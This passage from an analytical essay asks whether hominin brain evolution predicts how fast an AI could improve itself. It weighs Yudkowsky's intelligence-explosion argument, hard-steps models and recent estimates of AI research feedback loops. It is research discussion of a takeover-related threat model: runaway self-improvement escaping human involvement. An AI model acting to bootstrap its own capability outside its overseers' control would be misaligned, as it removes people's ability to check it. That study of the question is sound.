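Anyone who assumes steady outside pressure and then adds reinvestment may be counting the feedback twice. In the last row, hominin history already includes all the acceleration that reinvestment can provide. The machine might improve much faster, but its growth would follow the same power of time. Nobody has measured *g*, and it may have been close to zero. Still, the case for an explosion in this model requires either that feedback between culture and brains was weak or that *b* is large enough to make up for strong feedback.

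People have deliberately improved their own thinking in one way, by inventing tools for it. Baum mentions the axiomatic method, in which mathematicians derive results from a few stated assumptions. He argued that such inventions change how people think, and that each can help people invent more. This process is the closest thing to cognitive reinvestment in the human past. Yudkowsky accepted that much of our mental software may be cultural, but compared using it to pulling levers on a machine that nobody built. Advice on how to test a theory may help a person a great deal, but it does nothing without a brain to follow it. Most of the loop's visible results also came after brains had stopped growing, so skulls can't be used to measure it.

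### Does a self-improving system either stall or break through?

Yudkowsky expects that a mind trying to improve itself without outside help will either get stuck or enter a fast intelligence explosion. He thinks slow, steady progress is possible in a border region between the two, but that this region may be narrow and any mind in it would be moving towards the explosion. A summary of his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the likelihood of progress on a human scale "unbelievably low".

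If *ab* is below 1, a mind keeps improving forever without stalling or exploding, so the equations above do not produce such a split. When *b* is 1, this includes every case of diminishing returns of this form, so the outcome occurs across a wide range of values and not just at the boundary between stalling and exploding.

We have to add a threshold to get a stall. Yudkowsky implies one when he suggests that mice would do little better than chance at modifying mice. Suppose that a mind loses one unit of design work per unit of time to its own mistakes, so that d*C*/d*t* = *I* − 1. A mind with an ability of exactly 1 makes no progress. If *a* is 1, the distance from this threshold grows as *e*^*t*, so a mind that starts one percent above it reaches twice the threshold ability after 4.6 units of time. A mind that starts one percent below it gets worse, or gives up modifying itself. Few minds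 will stay near the threshold for long, as Yudkowsky predicted.

But if *a* is 0.5, the threshold is just as unstable, and a mind that gets past it ends up improving steadily, by about half a unit of ability per unit of time, rather than explosively. A threshold is enough to make the border between stalling and improving narrow, but improvement can become explosive only if *ab* is also at least 1.

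The evidence so far mostly concerns systems that stalled. In 2013, Yudkowsky said that the first half of his prediction seemed to be coming true, because every existing AI got stuck without human help. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on itself, but it speeds itself up only once. Such cases show that stalling is common, but not what happens to a system that doesn't stall.

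AI systems that help to write code and run experiments for their successors have neither stalled nor exploded, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because people still choose the goals and do part of the work. Human help may carry AI gradually through the region where a system working alone would be stuck. Ord describes a possible path in which progress starts out exponential at human speed, then accelerates as AI shortens the rounds. When the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a higher rate and finally levels off.

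How fast this appears from outside depends heavily on how long each round takes. If each round improves ability by 10 percent and takes six months, ability doubles in about 3.6 years, which is slow enough for people to watch it happen. If each round takes a week, ability doubles in just over seven weeks. Yudkowsky's prediction is reasonable for a mind working alone near a threshold, with returns at least as good as linear, but it is much less convincing for a company in which people and machines share the work.

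### What hominin evolution can and cannot test

Hominin evolution can rule out a few hypotheses about the returns on improving a mind, most of them extreme.

| Hypothesis | Can hominin evolution reject it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each of several equal gains in ability needs a brain ten times larger | Yes | Brains grew less than fourfold between *Australopithecus* and living people |
| Each equal gain needs a brain twice as large | Only if the whole improvement amounts to more than about two gains | Nobody has a scale of ability that covers both species |
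| Only a designer with foresight can produce a human-level mind | Yes | Natural selection has no foresight |
| Partial improvements to a mind are useless until every part is right | Yes, for the minds that evolution passed through | Less able minds survived and led to abler ones |
| Returns on selection diminish mildly | No | We don't know how selection pressure changed |
| Abler minds do design work much faster | No | Hominins never designed their brains |
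| Improvement gets much harder above the human level | No | No hominin got that far |

The fourth row comes from Yudkowsky's exchange with Baum, who had called the problem of creating intelligence NP-hard. Every known method for solving NP-hard problems requires a search that grows exponentially in the worst cases. Yudkowsky replied that such problems are hard because many failed attempts teach you nothing about the rare solution, as with a combination lock. If *any* degree of intelligence were that hard to find, he argued, every animal before the first humans would have had none, and evolution would have hit on human intelligence by sheer luck.

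This is a good argument against a combination lock. But he also wrote that hominin history might or might not have accelerated but "certainly wasn't logarithmic", meaning that successive equal gains in intelligence did not take exponentially more generations. That is too confident, because we can't say which gains were equal.

Yudkowsky also relayed Justin Corwin's objection that evolution may have been searching among designs so poor that large improvements were still easy to find, in which case further improvements could be harder. Yudkowsky thought an AI would still make an enormous leap before reaching that point. That could be true, but hominin history can't confirm it, because it doesn't show how far above human intelligence improvements become hard to find.

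His better answer is that he knows of no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply just above the human level. That would be an odd coincidence, but returns could also decline gradually over a long range. Ord shows that even precise measurements over a limited range can't settle whether growth will eventually become infinite, unless we assume a particular form for the curve. Growth could speed up or slow down enough outside that range to change the outcome. So even if we knew the exact value of *a* for every hominin from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*, we still wouldn't know how hard it is to improve a mind that is already better than ours.

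## Does evolution's difficulty predict engineers' difficulty?

Even a perfectly measured hominin return curve would describe what natural selection achieved with random mutations, which AI developers don't rely on. In step 5 of his argument, Yudkowsky claims that engineers face a curve no worse in shape than evolution's. But he directly argues only for the weaker claim that engineers should find improvement easier than evolution did at every point on the curve.

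### Foresight and the wheel

His main reason is that engineers have foresight. A design like the freely turning wheel has no useful halfway versions for selection to build on, but an engineer can plan the whole thing and fix problems in the design before making anything.

Selection is also slow and wasteful. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that every 2 percent improvement to car engines since the Model T had needed a thousand generations to spread and had only a 4 percent chance of spreading. He expects selection to get stuck where engineers would carry on, rather than the other way round.

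That is plausible for most designs, but he mentions an exception himself. Engineers had not yet built a machine that fully copies itself, which bacteria do all the time. Foresight also helps less when designers don't understand what they are designing. As Ngo pointed out, developers leave the details of a neural network to a training procedure. That procedure makes many small changes, each slightly reducing the network's errors, so in this respect it is closer to evolution than to an engineer drawing a wheel.

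Evolution also had far more resources. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of brains in one year. They assumed a billion years of evolution, with 10^25 neurons in the world's animals at any time. The simulation would require between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16. If computing power grew tenfold every 6.7 years, as they assumed, reaching even the lowest estimate would take a century.

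Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the arms races between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or 25. They also point out that confidence in engineers' cleverness has to be based on something other than evolution. Someone with enough of that confidence wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

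### Eighty years, then ninety

As an example of a lower curve with a different shape, Yudkowsky imagines engineers taking eighty years to build an AI as able as *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach the human level. The table compares this with evolution's timetable, which starts 560 million years ago. That is around the latest date Shulman and Bostrom give for the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system.

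| Stretch | Evolution | Engineers | Years of evolution per year of engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wormlike ancestor to *Homo erectus* | 558 million years | 80 years | 7 million |
| *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* | 1.8 million years | 90 years | 20,000 |

Engineers are much faster than evolution in both rows, but their advantage is about 350 times smaller in the second. If it had stayed the same, the second stretch would have taken them about three months.

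Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if events went like this. He sees no evidence for such an irregularity, and he points out that evolution took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us, even allowing for some increase in selection pressure. He also argues that anyone who can build a *Homo erectus* can already build a cerebral cortex, a cerebellum and the parts of the brain that recognize objects. Humans and chimpanzees share nearly all of this, so he compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake that engineers would already have baked.

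The argument from time conflicts with his own concession that selection on brains may have risen a thousandfold since *Homo erectus*. If it rose 350-fold, the amounts of selection evolution needed for the two stretches would be in the ratio 80 to 90, the same as the engineers' times in years. If it rose a thousandfold, engineers who kept a constant advantage would need about 260 years for the second stretch. The eighty–ninety case therefore requires only a history of selection that he considers possible, not a strange irregularity.

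The anatomical argument holds up better because it doesn't depend on how strong selection was. But it assumes that engineers will build something like a *Homo erectus* brain on the way. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in a footnote. If a visitor from the future told him that the eighty–ninety case had come true, he would conclude that engineers had reached *Homo erectus*-level performance some other way, much as chess programs play well without thinking like people.

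### Observers exist only where evolution succeeded

All of this reasoning assumes that human evolution is a fair sample of what evolution can do, which may be false. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it evolved almost everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. We may therefore be unable to infer anything from our own existence about how hard intelligence was to evolve.

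Philosophers disagree about whether evolution's difficulty predicts engineers' difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a thought experiment about a fair coin. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up and learn that your room is one of the first ten.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, here the people in the rooms. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one percent are after tails, so once you learn that you are in one of those ten rooms, you should be about 99 percent confident of heads. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and learning it brings the odds back to even.

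Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption multiplies the odds that intelligence is easy to evolve, rather than hard, by 10^1000. This would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation. The assumption also implies that anyone who assigns a nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like us should become certain that there are.

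If we use only the self-sampling assumption and the reference class contains only evolved intelligent beings, our existence favours neither hypothesis. We then need evidence that the selection effect couldn't have produced, such as clever animals outside our own line. Our existence required intelligent ancestors, but it didn't require crows that make hooks out of wire or octopuses that use tools. Both share that wormlike ancestor with us, so evolution reached this level of ability more than once.

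However, an octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution could never have extended to human-level thought. The ancestor may also have had an unusually promising nervous system, which every lineage would have inherited. In his slides, Shulman lists the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from such an ancestor, the ancestor's brain was unusually easy to extend, or getting from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to ours was itself a very improbable step. The last possibility would weaken Yudkowsky's argument most.

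### Five locks in one hour

The timing of evolution provides some evidence about where such a "hard step" could be. A hard step is a necessary one that would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from Hanson in which people try to pick five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Each person has one hour, and we hear only about those who open all five.

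In one of Hanson's successful runs, the times from shortest to longest were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two shortest probably belong to the two easiest locks, but we can't tell which of the other three locks took which time. The 100-hour lock has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of opening in any given minute, and the 10-hour lock has about a 1 in 600 chance. For each lock, this chance is practically the same in the first minute as in the last. Once we know that one of these locks opened within the hour, its difficulty cancels out, and it is about equally likely to have opened in any minute.

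Hard steps should therefore fall at random across the time available, with long gaps between them. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years. If five hard steps fall at random in that period, a particular gap has about a 0.5 percent chance of lasting five million years or less, which is Yudkowsky's figure for the time from *Australopithecus* to us. The chance rises to 4.5 percent for fifty million years, roughly the time since our ancestors were about as intelligent as mice. So Yudkowsky calls the five-million-year interval too short to be a plausible hard step, and the fifty-million-year interval improbable but not quite impossible.

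This argument works only if the wait for the improbable step began with *Australopithecus*. The step may have been possible for any reasonably clever animal, in which case many lineages had gone hundreds of millions of years without taking it before ours happened to. Also, if everything after the last hard step is easy, observers on any planet should appear soon after that step. Shulman and Bostrom claim only that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and even one would be enough to undermine the inference from hominin evolution to how hard the problem is for engineers.

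Timing is better at ruling out a long series of lucky breaks, or "hard steps." The time between the last step and the end of a planet's habitability should be about as long as a typical gap between steps, and Earth seems to have about a billion years left. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's calculation that with seven hard steps, only 21 percent of planets with intelligent life would have produced it as early as ours did. If luck had sped up brain evolution through hundreds of hard steps, hardly any habitable time should remain.

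Yudkowsky adds that a step can be hard for evolution but easy for engineers, like making a wheel. He also claims that if selection needs 10^100 tries but eventually succeeds, the problem still can't be very hard in an absolute sense, because evolution is so stupid. That doesn't follow, because a lock with a hundred-digit combination is just as hard for an engineer who can only guess. He suggests more convincingly that if something about mice turned out to be mysteriously difficult, engineers could take mice apart and look.

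### Were there any hard steps?

The whole hard-steps model may be wrong. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) surveys published lists of hard steps and takes the five most popular: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by only a factor of two or three, roughly as the model predicts. Every list surveyed includes *Homo sapiens*.

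Each of these steps seems to have happened only once, which is why people usually count them as improbable. Mills and colleagues give other explanations. Similar lineages may have evolved and died out without leaving recognizable fossils. The first lineage to take a step may also have kept others from following by occupying the available niche or changing the environment. Similarly, biologists long thought that the ancient merger in which a complex cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium, giving rise to plants and algae, was unique. Then they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar around 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, biologists would not know about them.

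For humans, the second explanation is easy to believe. Neanderthals, whose brains were larger on average than ours, survived until about 40,000 years ago, and our species may have helped to eliminate them. Mills and colleagues add that tool use, problem-solving and most other ingredients of human intelligence exist in other animals to some degree. They propose a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, which they don't claim to have refuted. In their alternative, humans arrived so late because suitable conditions on Earth developed slowly.

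If they are right, there is less reason to fear that human evolution was a fluke. But their alternative also weakens the argument from timing, which assumes that a step could happen at any point in billions of years. Suppose that suitable conditions for a technological species began with *Australopithecus* and would last fifty million years. A single hard step would then have a one in ten chance of happening in the first five million years, instead of one in 200. So even if the environment determined when most steps happened, one step among the hominins could still have been an improbable event that the timing would not reveal.

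### Is there a ladder from mouse to human?

Yudkowsky pictures intelligence as a scale that runs from a rock through bacteria, spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees to people. In 2013 he thought AI was somewhere below the mouse and moving up slowly but steadily. He thought observers missed this because they were used to a scale that runs only from the village idiot to Einstein.

He also thought any hidden hard step would probably come before the mouse. If engineers built "lizard-equivalent AI" and then made no progress for twenty years, they might have hit that step. Once someone got an AI past it, the rest could be easy.

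Actual AI systems have no clear place on this ladder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that recent models generally beat people given eight to forty hours on an optimization problem, such as making code run faster. The same models often fail at complex debugging. Neither skill distinguishes a lizard from a spider. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they started with the products of human culture and never had to pass through a mouse-like stage.

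Yudkowsky allowed for unevenness in his footnotes, which mention an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* and outsized programming ability, and another that finds large primes far faster than a lizard but can't eat cheese. These possibilities matter more than their place in the footnotes suggests, because the eighty–ninety case requires "*Homo erectus*-level AI" to be a recognizable stage, and nothing so far has corresponded to it. AI may gain the abilities that evolved last while still lacking some of the older ones.

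Self-improvement can also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest where a computer can easily check the result. An AI could therefore become very good at improving certain algorithms while advancing much less in other work. Progress could also come in spurts. If training a model requires two processes and AI speeds up only one, the gains shrink as the other takes up most of the time. Hominins don't offer a comparison, since selection always acted on the whole animal.

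### Measuring the returns directly

AI research now provides measurements of how hard it is for engineers to improve intelligence, which hominin evolution was supposed to help us guess. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1: how much algorithms improve with research effort, how much AI's abilities improve with better algorithms, and how much research effort increases with AI's abilities.

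In the earlier model, growth became explosive if *ab* exceeded 1. The first two quantities together correspond to *a*, the return on design effort, and the third is *b*, the extra design work a more capable mind does.

They set the first quantity at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Efficiency here means how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points. Progress can sustain its own acceleration only if those seven points also roughly triple research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

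Cunningham and colleagues base the actual figure on a report from Anthropic's engineers that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which makes *ab* about 0.56. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, a group that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point.

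They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, but they call the calculation very rough, and small changes can reverse the conclusion. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold. They also cite a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and 9 percent would be enough. But Epoch AI suggests that much of this progress may come from better data, or from a few changes that help mainly at large scale, in which case better algorithms would help less without more computers.

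AI developers report that AI is doing more of their work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also cite a comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. These companies have an interest in the answer, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a smaller change. The share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2 to 8 percent in a year.

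None of this alone shows that the loop is close to sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress speed up.

Other estimates concern what happens after AI takes over the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates the return on software research at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress speeds up if the return is above 1. The paper gives about 60 percent odds that progress would accelerate, at least at first, after the initial boost from automation. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) reports estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall on both sides of 1, based on data that Ho and Whitfill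 consider very imperfect.

Even a return above 1 might not be enough. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add that extra thinking must also be able to replace computing power in research. If researchers have to test every idea with a large experiment, a million AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for computers. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell adds that dividing research among so many workers and combining their results may be hard.

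There is also some direct evidence of diminishing returns. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Manish Shetty argue that AI agents can improve an algorithm a lot if only people have worked on it before, but much less if other agents already have. Two agents are therefore worth less than two people, even if one agent is worth one person.

These estimates are poor, but they are about AI research itself, so a forecast for the next few years should give them far more weight than evidence from hominin brains. We can't use hominin evolution to decide between the estimates above 1 and those below it, because its own value of *a* could be well above or below 1 depending on how selection changed, and nobody knows how to convert that value to a scale that fits software.

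The fossils would matter more if they covered a case that today's measurements miss. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, gives a reason to doubt that experiments in the next year or two can settle the question, which is that current AI probably can't do all of AI research without people. Returns might diminish for such systems but still be explosive for one that could do all of the research. The fossils don't cover that case either, because hominins never redesigned their own brains.
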